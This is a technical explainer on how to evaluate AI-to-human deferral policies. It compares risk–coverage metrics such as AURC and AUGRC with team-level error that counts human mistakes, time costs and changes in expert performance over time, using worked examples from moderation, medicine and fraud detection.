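# Measuring deferral policies by team outcomes instead of risk–coverage curves

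## What deferral policies do and how risk–coverage curves score them

A deferral policy is a rule that decides, case by case, whether a machine-learning model or a person acts. Content moderation on large online platforms is a common example. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how an algorithm filters out the posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and a team of human moderators screens the rest. The ambiguous posts go to people because people can draw on cultural context and common sense, as *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out.

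The same rule leaves much less time for a response in a cockpit. Suppose a model flies the approach and cross-checks the sensors. Two airspeed readings drift apart, the model's confidence falls below a threshold, and the policy hands the aircraft to the pilot with an alert. A moderator can take ten minutes over a difficult post with little consequence, but the pilot's time budget, the time between the handover and the moment when a correct response no longer helps, may be a few seconds. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a similar case on the road, in which a driving network disengages and alerts the human driver, who is "hopefully not sleeping at that time".

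### From confidence thresholds to learning to defer

Selective prediction, in which the model withholds its answer when its confidence is low, is the older and simpler way to build such a policy. Chow worked out the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes his model, which assigns one penalty to a wrong prediction and another to an abstention. The best strategy is to abstain whenever the expected penalty for predicting exceeds the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for an abstention, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

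Those penalties can be hard to set. Franc and colleagues mention applications where the two are measured in different physical units, and Geifman and El-Yaniv give the disengagement of a self-driving car as an example that is hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead let the user choose a tolerable error rate. Their algorithm then searches for a confidence threshold that, with high probability, keeps the model's error on the cases it answers below that rate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the method guaranteed an error of at most 1% (with 99.9% confidence) while the network still answered more than 78% of the images. The confidence score was the network's largest output probability.

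Neither scheme accounts for who receives the withheld cases. Mozannar and Sontag state that selective classification assumes no downstream expert. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) included that expert by training the deferral policy with data on both the human's and the model's performance, an approach they called learning to defer. Their example is a melanoma detector that is poor at spotting non-pigmented melanomas and therefore passes possible ones to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, it may be better for the model to answer despite its uncertainty. They also proved that training with a fixed penalty per abstention is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for an oracle who never errs.

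Mozannar and Sontag showed that when all errors count the same, the best rule is to defer whenever the human is at least as likely as the model to be right on the case. This rule can conflict with a confidence threshold. For example, a model's confidence might be 60% on one post, of a kind moderators get right half the time, and 90% on another, of a kind they get right 97% of the time. A threshold of 80% sends the first post to a moderator and leaves the second to the model, while the best rule does the opposite.

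To learn that rule from data, they add "defer" to the network's outputs as one more class. Write $p_y$ for the probability that the network gives to the correct label, $p_\perp$ for the probability it gives to deferring, and $m$ for the human's recorded decision. The training loss on a case is then

$$-\log p_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp .$$

The second term rewards deferral only on cases where the human was right. Minimising this loss over all possible functions yields the best rule, which is not guaranteed for the loss of Madras and colleagues. Training the classifier and the deferral policy together also changes the classifier. In a toy example from the same paper, the classifier can draw only straight boundaries and the expert is always right on the larger of two groups. A classifier trained alone will probably end up with a boundary that separates the classes in neither group,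 while one trained with the policy can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a deferral policy needs estimates fine-grained enough to show where the human predicts better and where the system does. When the human relies on information the system cannot observe, such as a doctor's long acquaintance with a patient, some routing error will probably remain no matter how much data the system has.

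### Coverage, selective risk and the curve

The usual way to score a policy comes from selective prediction. Coverage is the share of all cases that the model handles itself. Selective risk is the model's error rate on the cases it handles itself. For $N$ cases, let $e_i = 1$ when the model is wrong on case $i$ and $a_i = 1$ when the model keeps that case, with 0 otherwise:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i e_i a_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

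Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are informative, also lowers selective risk. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies.

Ten cases are enough to draw a risk–coverage curve. In this example, the cases are ranked from the model's most confident answer to its least confident, and the model is wrong at ranks 4, 9 and 10. The last column of the table shows the same errors divided by all ten cases instead of by the cases kept.

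| Cases kept | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk | Errors ÷ all ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 25% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 16.7% | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 1 | 14.3% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2 | 22.2% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3 | 30% | 0.3 |

At coverage 0.5, the model makes one error in five answers, or 20%. At coverage 0.8, the error rate drops to 12.5% because the three extra answers are all correct. At full coverage, it is 30%, the model's overall error rate. So the curve need not rise steadily. The mistake at rank 4 raises it to 25%, the next four correct answers lower it, and the last two answers, both wrong, raise it again.

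People usually compare methods by a single number, commonly the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. On a finite test set, AURC is often computed as the mean selective risk over all cut-offs, which here is 0.141. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) both compute it this way. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the expected selective risk when coverage is picked at random. Nobody runs a policy that way. *ShiftGuard* also reports selective risk at fixed coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, which is closer to what someone using one particular setting needs.

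### Generalised risk

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, accept the use of selective risk at one fixed threshold, where it can give a patient the probability that an accepted diagnosis is wrong. They object to averaging it over thresholds, because the average gives too much weight to errors the model makes with high confidence.

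In the ten-case example, the error at rank 4 accounts for most of the AURC. At each cut-off from 4 to 10, it adds 1 divided by the number of cases kept, so its contribution falls from 1/4 to 1/10. Averaged over all ten cut-offs, this comes to 0.110, or 78% of the AURC. The errors at ranks 9 and 10 contribute 0.021 and 0.010. Moving the early error from rank 4 to rank 1 raises the AURC from 0.141 to 0.324, even though the model makes the same number of mistakes and only one of them has moved, by three positions.

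*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the same weighting for unlimited data. An error has weight $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of cases on which the model is no more confident than on that error. The weight is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the confidence ranking and 4.6 for one at the 99th percentile, and it grows without bound as $G$ approaches 1.

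A few confident errors can therefore decide a comparison, as Traub and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. They compared a score from DeepGamblers, a training method that gives the network an extra output for abstaining, with a score from repeated runs of a network with random parts switched off. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and was better at ranking errors below correct answers, but its AURC was worse, mainly because of a few very confident errors out of 446 in all. The images behind such errors were highly ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may magnify faults in the dataset.

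Their replacement is generalised risk, the share of all cases that the model both keeps and gets wrong:

$$\text{generalised risk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i a_i .$$

This is the last column of the table. The denominator stays fixed as coverage falls, so each error counts in proportion to the number of cut-offs at which the model keeps it: 0.07 for rank 4, 0.02 for rank 9 and 0.01 for rank 10. The mean over the ten cut-offs is 0.100. Moving the early error to rank 1 raises the mean to 0.130, a much smaller increase than under AURC.

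The area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC) has a closed form:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2 .$$

Here acc is the model's accuracy, and $\text{AUROC}_f$, the failure AUROC, is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn error. Improving either one while the other stays fixed always lowers the AUGRC, but does not always lower the AURC. In the example, accuracy is 0.7, and 17 of the 21 pairs of a correct answer and an error are in the right order, which gives an AUGRC of 0.085. A perfect ranking of the same ten answers would give 0.045, and random confidence scores would give 0.15 on average.

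The figures 0.085 and 0.100 come from different conventions. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.085. Averaging over the cut-offs adds the error rate divided by twice the number of cases, here 0.3/20 = 0.015. Each error adds the same extra amount, so the convention can change a comparison only between models that make different numbers of errors, and its effect shrinks as the test set grows. Still, it is a reason to check how two papers computed AUGRC before comparing their figures.

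When Traub and colleagues evaluated 13 confidence scores on six image datasets with both metrics, the top three methods differed between the metrics on five of the six datasets. The rankings under each metric were stable across 500 resamples of the test data, so chance in the test sets is an unlikely explanation. The benchmark doesn't show which metric ranks the methods better. The reason to prefer one is the weighting argument, which looks sound if you think a method with better accuracy and better confidence ranking should win.

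Later work has not settled on either metric. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to systems with two confidence scores. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) replaces AUGRC with excess AURC, which is AURC minus the value that a perfect ranking would reach. On its data the two metrics largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare diseases, derives a limit of AUGRC from its closed form. Two confidence scores taken from the same model share its accuracy, so only the failure AUROC term can differ, and AUGRC must rank the scores in the same order as the failure AUROC does. AUGRC therefore adds information only where the competing methods also differ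 in accuracy.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *UtilityBench* that standard metrics treat a slip in an algebra exercise and a wrong drug dosage as equally bad. They score a correct answer as 1, give each question its own penalty $L$ for a wrong answer, and penalize refusing a question that has an answer, since the user must then turn to customer support or another system. The refusal penalty is 2 in their main setting, so the best policy for an answerable question is to answer when the probability of being right is at least $(L-2)/(1+L)$, which is 25% for $L=3$ and 73% for $L=10$. This scoring changes how models rank. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% of the answerable questions correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 75%, yet Gemini scored higher because it avoided more of the heavily penalized errors and more often refused the questions that should be refused. But the penalty for refusing an answerable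 question is the same whether the person who then takes the question answers it well, badly or too late.

### What happens to a deferred case

AURC and AUGRC do not penalise deferral, even by a constant amount. Both sum the terms $e_i a_i$, and a deferred case has $a_i = 0$. Selective risk excludes the case from both the numerator and the denominator, while generalised risk keeps it in the denominator, where it has the same effect as a case decided correctly. Franc and colleagues note that the model's predictions on rejected cases can be arbitrary, since they do not count towards selective risk. The person's decisions on those cases do not count either. This holds even where a paper's wording suggests that a clinician will decide the deferred cases. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), the policy defers the least confident predictions,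 and the risk is the error rate among those it retains.

In the ten-case example, at coverage 0.8, a person receives the cases at ranks 9 and 10. Team error, the share of all cases decided wrongly by anyone, is one in ten if the person gets both right and three in ten if they get both wrong. Selective risk is 12.5% and generalised risk is 10% either way, because neither metric counts errors on deferred cases. Both also stay the same whether the person needs a second or an hour.

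## Calculating the error rate of the model and the human together

Team error counts the mistakes on both sides of the handover. As before, $e_i = 1$ when the model is wrong on case $i$ and $a_i = 1$ when the model keeps it. Let $h_i = 1$ when a person who receives case $i$ decides it wrongly or too late. Exactly one of the two decides each case, so

$$\text{team error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i e_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-a_i)\,h_i .$$

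The first term is generalised risk. It equals coverage times selective risk, because selective risk is the same sum divided by the number of kept cases. The second term splits the same way, into the share of cases deferred and the deferred-case error, which is the share of deferred cases that end in a wrong or late human decision. This gives

$$\text{team error} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selective risk} + (1-\text{coverage}) \times \text{deferred-case error}.$$

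Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, use the same formula with success rates in place of error rates.

### Two policies at 90% coverage

Suppose two deferral policies run on the same 10,000 cases, and each leaves 9,000 to the model and sends 1,000 to people. Policy A has a selective risk of 2% and a deferred-case error of 30%. The model makes 180 errors and people make 300, so team error is 480 in 10,000, or 4.8%. Policy B has a selective risk of 2.5% and a deferred-case error of 15%. The model makes 225 errors and people make 150, so team error is 375 in 10,000, or 3.75%. Policy A is better on the risk–coverage curve at 90% coverage, but the team makes 105 fewer errors with B.

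This can happen when the cases that confuse the model also confuse people. A scan too blurred for the network may also be too blurred for the radiologist. Policy A is better at finding the model's mistakes, but it sends people many cases that they often get wrong too. Policy B leaves some of those cases with the model and sends people cases they can solve, which results in 45 more model errors but 150 fewer human errors.

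Write $c$ for coverage, $r$ for selective risk and $d$ for deferred-case error. At equal coverage the policies tie when

$$d_A - d_B = \frac{c}{1-c}\,(r_B - r_A) = 9 \times 0.5 = 4.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If A stays at 30%, B ties with it at a deferred-case error of 25.5%. If B stays at 15%, A ties at 19.5%.

The multiplier $c/(1-c)$ depends heavily on coverage. At 50% coverage it is 1, so a half-point advantage in selective risk is cancelled if people's error rate on the deferred cases is half a point higher. At 99% coverage it is 99, and their error rate would have to be 49.5 points higher to cancel the same advantage. Selective risk alone is therefore often enough to rank systems that defer one case in a hundred, at least if all errors are about equally serious.

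### What ranking by the curve takes for granted

Someone who picks a policy from its risk–coverage curve leaves out the second term of the formula. That is safe if four things hold:

- People answer every deferred case correctly.
- They answer at once, so no answer comes too late to help.
- Their time costs nothing.
- They do equally well under every policy, whichever cases it sends them.

The last assumption matters most, and policies A and B violate it. If two policies have the same coverage and the same deferred-case error, the second term is the same for both, so the policy with lower selective risk has lower team error, even if people get half of their cases wrong.

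The other three matter once coverage varies. Lowering coverage usually reduces selective risk, which looks like an improvement in safety on the curve, but it can also raise team error. Suppose the model errs on 10% of the next batch of cases and people would err on 15% of them. Deferring the batch raises team error, yet it lowers selective risk if the model's error rate on the remaining cases is below 10%.

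*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) scores content moderation by the combined accuracy of the model and moderators, with a limit on how many comments the moderators can review. It explicitly assumes that the moderators label every comment they receive correctly. Combined accuracy is then the model's own accuracy plus the share of comments deferred multiplied by the share of those comments that the model would have got wrong.

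In the example, suppose both policies use the same model, which alone would get 500 of the 10,000 cases wrong. Policy A defers 320 of those 500 and policy B defers 275. If the moderators made no mistakes, combined accuracy would be 98.2% under A and 97.75% under B.

*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) instead adds a fixed penalty for each rejected case. The penalty allows for human error, but at equal coverage it is the same for both policies, so A still scores better. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes a measure that includes the deferred cases. It is the share of all cases that the model either keeps and gets right, or rejects and would have got wrong. A rejected mistake counts as a success even if the person makes the same mistake.

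Current clinical work uses similar scores. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) evaluates its system on the automatically accepted cases and reports the reduction in accepted errors compared with accepting everything. A policy that defers every case would achieve a reduction of 100%, so the figure means little without coverage, which the paper also defines. The measures compare as follows on the example:

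| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 2% | 2.5% | A |
| Reduction in accepted model errors | 64% | 55% | A |
| Kept and right, or deferred and model wrong | 91.4% | 90.5% | A |
| Accuracy if people never err | 98.2% | 97.75% | A |
| Accuracy with the actual human errors | 95.2% | 96.25% | B |

Only the last row uses any information about what people did with their 1,000 cases.

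### Unequal errors and the cost of human time

Team error treats all mistakes alike and human work as free. To drop both simplifications, let $C_M$ be the cost of a model error on a kept case, $C_H$ the cost of a human error on a deferred one, and $k$ the cost of the human time that a deferred case takes. The expected cost per case is

$$c\,r\,C_M + (1-c)\,(d\,C_H + k).$$

This calculation leaves out the cost of running the model because the model processes every case under both policies. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) allows for such costs in its training objective, with separate terms for the human and the model that can vary by case.

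If human time costs the same under both policies, A and B tie when $45\,C_M = 150\,C_H$, which means a model error costs 3⅓ times as much as a human error. Above that ratio, A is better. The ratio could be that high because nobody looks at a kept case again, so a mistake may go unnoticed for longer. Where a missed disease is far worse than a false alarm, $r$ and $d$ also have to be split by type of error, because a policy can reduce total errors while producing more of the worse kind.

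Human time can also reverse the ranking. If every error costs \$50, whoever makes it, policy A's errors cost \$24,000 and policy B's cost \$18,750, a difference of \$5.25 per deferred case. At \$30 an hour, that pays for ten and a half minutes of human time. If policy B's deferred cases take people more than that much longer, on average, than policy A's, then A is cheaper overall.

By the same reasoning, deferring a single case is worthwhile if the drop in the probability of error, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the person's time. If an error costs \$50 and the person's time costs \$2 per case, the person must be more than 4 percentage points less likely to err than the model. Chow's penalty for abstaining is fixed, but the actual cost of deferring varies by case because it includes the expected cost of the person's errors as well as their time.

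Even $k$ is only roughly constant, because once people are busy, each extra deferral delays the others. Mozannar and colleagues deal with this by capping the share of cases that the model may defer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem in fraud detection. If one analyst is better than her colleagues on every case, a rule that picks the best decision-maker for each case sends them all to her, when she should get only the cases on which the others are most likely to err.

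### Comparing the team with the human alone and the model alone

Whether a team error of 3.75% is good depends on how well the model and the people would each have done alone on the same cases. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) define synergy as a team being more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. Nalisnick and colleagues hope for a slightly weaker result, that a team never does worse than its best member.

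With a deferral policy, the team beats the model alone if people make fewer errors on the deferred cases than the model would have. It beats people alone if the model makes fewer errors on the cases it keeps than people would have.

Suppose that people working through all 10,000 cases would get 400 wrong. Using the earlier prices of \$50 per error and \$2 of human time per case:

| Who decides | Errors | Error rate | Human decisions | Total cost |
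|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 500 | 5% | 0 | \$25,000 |
| People alone | 400 | 4% | 10,000 | \$40,000 |
| Policy A | 480 | 4.8% | 1,000 | \$26,000 |
| Policy B | 375 | 3.75% | 1,000 | \$20,750 |

Policy A is more accurate than the model alone but less accurate than people alone. People make 300 errors on its deferred cases where the model would have made 320, so 1,000 human decisions prevent 20 errors, which costs more than it saves at these prices. Policy B makes fewer errors and costs less than either Policy A or people alone. A team that is less accurate than people alone can still be worth running because it needs a tenth of the labour, but that justification depends on cost, which someone should calculate explicitly.

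Experiments suggest that the choice of baseline matters a lot. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the combination trailed whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.35 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found a shortfall of 0.23 in a largely separate set of studies.

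These averages cover many ways of working together, and results varied widely between experiments, so they don't predict how well a particular deferral policy will perform. In the 2026 analysis, splitting the work between human and AI was associated with better results, which is mildly encouraging for deferral. But that analysis was exploratory, and other differences between the experiments could explain the association.

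For a fair comparison, the "model alone" baseline should be the best model trained to work by itself. A classifier that learns together with a deferral policy can specialise in the cases it will keep, and Leitão and colleagues argue that this makes it useless on the cases it is likely to defer. Making that classifier answer every case would give an artificially weak baseline.

### What the risk–coverage curve is good for

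A risk–coverage curve can be computed from the model's answers, its confidence scores and the correct labels, without recruiting human reviewers. Anyone with the same files gets the same curve. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives a typical example, in which the model is wrong on 7.3% of 1,218 test prompts. The most confident 80% of its answers include 25 errors among 975, or 2.6%, and the most confident 35% include none.

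Those figures also give part of the team calculation. The model makes 89 errors in total, so 64 of them are among its 243 least confident answers, a rate of 26%. Reviewers would improve on the model alone if they got less than 26% of those 243 wrong, but the curve doesn't show whether they would.

The risk–coverage curve also doesn't depend on any one workforce. The developer of a new confidence score doesn't know which hospitals will use it, how experienced their radiologists are or what threshold each will choose. Traub and colleagues argue that developing methods requires a measure that covers all thresholds, as the AUROC does for ordinary classifiers. Team error at one hospital depends on the score and on the staff, the length of their shifts and the design of the screen. If it falls after an update, the score may have improved or the staff may have changed. Changes in staff, shifts or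 screen design don't affect the curve. Chatrath and colleagues keep the area under the curve as a diagnostic of how well the confidence signal identifies cases the AI is likely to get wrong.

This seems a good reason to use the curve to test confidence scores, but a poor reason to use it to choose between policies A and B. A hospital making that choice has a particular workforce, whose errors affect patients.

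### What learning to defer repairs and what it keeps

Learning to defer takes human error into account. The objective in *Who Should Predict?*, which Mozannar and colleagues call the system error, applies the team error formula to the training cases, counting model errors where the model decides and human errors where the human decides. A method that minimised it would choose policy B. Madras and colleagues had already argued that a model in a larger pipeline should be judged by how the whole pipeline performs. Learning to defer requires a human decision as well as a correct label for each training case. In a chest X-ray example from Mozannar and colleagues, the label might come from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the human decision from another radiologist.

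But this objective treats the human as unchanging. Mozannar and colleagues model the person as "a fixed predictor", and Madras and colleagues as a "fixed, unknown black-box". In practice, the calculation uses one recorded answer per case, on the assumption that the person would give the same answer regardless of the hour, how many other cases they had already handled, or what the system displays when it defers.

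Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, show how this assumption can make the learning problem easier. They study a machine and a human who decide together over many rounds, and ask how much reward the pair loses compared with the best combination of their decision rules. If the human follows a fixed rule and the machine can only choose an action or defer, their bound on the loss grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of machine rules under consideration. If the human is learning too, the bound for their general algorithm grows at least with the square root of the number of rules. For 1,000 rules, those factors are about 2.6 and 32. The smaller bound also depends on restricting the machine's options. If the machine can give any kind of recommendation, they prove that the worst-case loss still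 grows at least with the square root of the number of rules, even when the human follows a fixed rule.

There is good reason to doubt that people's accuracy stays fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study with 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. This 11-point drop on healthy cases is more than twice the 4.5-point gap at which policies A and B tie. The paper proposes a deferral policy that takes into account whether the expert's recent answers were right. At test time, this information comes only from deferred cases, so between deferrals the policy uses the most recent result. It outperformed standard learning to defer on three tasks, though with simulated experts.

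In that work the expert's accuracy drifts over time, whatever the policy does. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), accuracy depends on how many cases the policy has deferred. Each deferral adds one to the person's workload, and as the workload grows, accuracy first rises as the person warms up and then falls. In one example curve, it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and then declines towards 50%. Deferring a case now can therefore make the person less accurate on every later one. These people are simulated too, and the shape of the curve is an assumption drawn from research on fatigue.

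Suppose policy B deferred 2,000 cases instead of 1,000, and the extra work raised the human error rate on deferred cases from 15% to 20%. Human errors would rise from 150 to 400. The model made only 225 errors on the cases it kept, so even if the extra deferrals removed all of them, team error would rise from 3.75% to 4%. If the human error rate stayed at 15% and the extra deferrals again removed all the model's errors, team error would fall to 3%.

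The handover message may also affect the error rate. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found significantly more false negatives in an experiment when clinicians were told that the AI had abstained.

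## Estimating team performance from past records and simulated experts

The cheapest way to estimate team error is to replay a deferral policy on historical labels, which requires no live system. An evaluator collects a model's answers and a person's answers on the same cases, then takes the person's answer where the policy defers and the model's answer everywhere else. Team error is the share of these answers that are wrong. The evaluator can reuse the same data to score any number of policies and thresholds.

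### The data that replay needs

Replaying a deferral policy on past records requires the model's answer on every case the policy leaves to the model, a person's answer on every case it defers, and correct labels that don't come from that person. Training a learning-to-defer system requires human answers on every case. Leitão and colleagues point out that a fraud team that reviews perhaps 5% of purchases can't supply them.

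To compare policies A and B from the earlier example, people need to answer only the cases that at least one policy defers. If the policies share 600 of their 1,000 deferred cases, that is 1,400 of the 10,000 cases. The difference in team error depends only on the 800 cases that exactly one policy defers, because the same party decides every other case under both policies. A sample of human answers is often enough. With answers on a random 200 of each policy's deferred cases, the gap of 1.05 percentage points between A and B would have a standard error of about 0.4 points.

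Records from a running deferral system are harder to use. Fraud analysts, for example, see the purchases on which the model was least confident, so the records contain no human decisions on purchases that only a different policy would defer. Leitão and colleagues warn against using a model of the analysts' behaviour to predict the missing decisions, because the purchases the analysts reviewed are not a random sample. Some correct labels are also missing, because nobody finds out whether a declined purchase was fraudulent. The records can therefore be used to count the frauds that analysts approved, but not the legitimate purchases they declined.

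### Why most published results rest on replay

A paper on learning to defer typically compares several methods at many thresholds. Testing every combination with people at work would take dozens of trials, while replaying recorded answers takes some computing time. The training data already contain human answers, so researchers can set some aside for testing.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) notes that large public datasets with several experts are lacking, so most authors simulate experts by adding errors to the correct labels. Mozannar and Sontag, for instance, simulated an expert who is always right on some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and guesses on the rest. *FiFAR* (2023), which introduces a fraud detection dataset, reports that Madras and colleagues instead used a second model with some extra information to simulate the human.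 If both models use the same learning algorithm, they may agree more often than a real person and a model would.

Both papers object that errors in simple simulations have little to do with how hard the case is, which can reverse a comparison between policies. People working alone would get 400 of the 10,000 example cases wrong. If a simulation spread those errors evenly, people would get about 40 of any 1,000 deferred cases wrong. Policy A's team would then make 180 + 40 = 220 errors and policy B's 225 + 40 = 265, so A would look better. With the actual human errors, which cluster on the cases that A defers, A's team makes 480 errors and B's makes 375.

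Team performance also depends on how accurate the simulated experts are. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses ten synthetic experts who are right about 80% of the time. It explains that a system rarely defers to experts who are too weak, and that nearly perfect experts make the classifier redundant. Choosing an accuracy in between is sensible for an informative benchmark, but the results can't show how often deferral helps in practice.

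Real recorded answers describe only the people who gave them. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, argue that it is unrealistic to obtain such records for a new decision-maker. Their system learns from each person's answers as they arrive, though it chooses what help to show the person rather than who decides. They tested it with 80 people.

### The effect of deferring a case

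*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of deferral as a medical researcher would measure the effect of a drug. Each case has two potential outcomes, $T(1)$ if the person decides it and $T(0)$ if the model does. Each outcome is 1 if the decision would be correct and 0 otherwise. The effect of deferring the case is $T(1)-T(0)$, which is +1 if only the person would be right, −1 if only the model would be right, and 0 if both would be right or both wrong.

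A drug trial never observes both outcomes for the same patient. A deferring system often allows it, because the model can also run on the cases it hands over. The average effect over the deferred cases is then a subtraction:

$$\tau_{\text{ATD}} = \text{person's accuracy on deferred cases} - \text{model's accuracy on deferred cases}.$$

On policy A's deferred cases, people are right 70% of the time and the model would have been right 68% of the time, so the effect of deferring is 2 percentage points, or one error prevented for every 50 cases deferred. For policy B the figures are 85% and 72.5%, an effect of 12.5 points, or one error prevented for every 8 cases.

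Palomba and colleagues prove that this effect, multiplied by the share of cases deferred, equals the team's gain in accuracy over the model alone. For A and B, the gains are 0.2 and 1.25 percentage points, which match the fall in team error from 5% to 4.8% and 3.75%. They criticise earlier work for reporting only overall accuracy, but this is more a criticism of reporting than of measurement, because the effect and overall accuracy can each be calculated from the other, given the share deferred and the accuracy of the model alone. Neither figure measures how people would have done on the cases that were not deferred.

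They used the method to evaluate seven deferral methods on five datasets: 50,000 synthetic cases, 10,000 everyday photographs, 10,000 galaxy images, 25,000 tweets and 4,400 chest X-rays. The human answers on the four real datasets came from existing annotations, so nobody in the study received a deferred case. For the most accurate method on each dataset, the effect at 90% coverage was about 40 points on the synthetic cases, 27 on the photographs and 30 on the tweets. On the X-rays, it peaked at 21 points, at 80% coverage.

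Galaxy images were the exception. The model was more accurate than a single annotator, and deferring every image would have lowered accuracy by about 10 points, even though the comparison slightly favoured the annotator. The correct label was the majority view of 30 annotators, including that one. At 90% coverage the effect was +9.6 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

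The same subtraction works for subgroups. On the X-rays, deferral at 80% coverage raised accuracy on male patients by 26 points, while the gain for female patients was smaller and not statistically significant. The test set had only about 175 deferred X-rays at that coverage across both sexes, too few to support Palomba and colleagues' conclusion that deferral benefits men but not women. The result is a good reason to collect more data on women.

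### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

The model's answers on deferred cases are sometimes unavailable, for example because running the model is expensive or because a company refuses to share unused answers with an auditor. In these situations, Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, a method from economics and education research that compares cases just above and just below a cut-off.

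The policy gives each case a deferral score and hands the case to a person if the score reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, cases with scores of 0.599 and 0.601 are probably very similar, but only the second goes to a person. If average accuracy would otherwise change smoothly with the score, any jump in accuracy at the threshold is the effect of having a person decide instead of the model.

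Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and the records near it look like this:

| Deferral score | Who decided | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45–0.50 | Model | 200 | 86% |
| 0.50–0.55 | Model | 200 | 83% |
| 0.55–0.60 | Model | 200 | 80% |
| 0.60–0.65 | Person | 200 | 88% |
| 0.65–0.70 | Person | 200 | 87% |
| 0.70–0.75 | Person | 200 | 86% |

The model's accuracy falls by 3 points per row, so a straight line through its three figures reaches 78.5% at a score of 0.60. The line through the person's figures reaches 88.5% there, so the estimated effect at the threshold is +10 points. Comparing the group averages, 87% for the person and 83% for the model, would give only 4 points, because the person received the harder cases.

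If human time is free, a positive effect means the policy should defer more. At the prices used earlier, deferring a case is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of error by more than 4 percentage points. An estimate of 10 points therefore favours a lower threshold, but with 1,200 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 19 points, so the true effect could be too small to justify deferring more. The records also can't show the effect at a score of 0.9, where the person might be far better than the model or no better at all.

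The results on the tweets show how the threshold effect relates to the other measures. These figures are for the training method that Mozannar and colleagues proposed in *Who Should Predict?*:

| Coverage | Team accuracy | Average effect on deferred cases (points) | Effect at the threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87.8% | – | – |
| 90% | 90.8% | +29.5 | +34.8 |
| 80% | 92.3% | +23.2 | +6.7 |
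| 70% | 93.0% | +17.2 | +12.7 |
| 60% | 92.8% | +12.4 | −6.8 |
| 50% | 92.4% | +9.1 | −9.2 |
| 0% | 90.8% | +3.1 | – |

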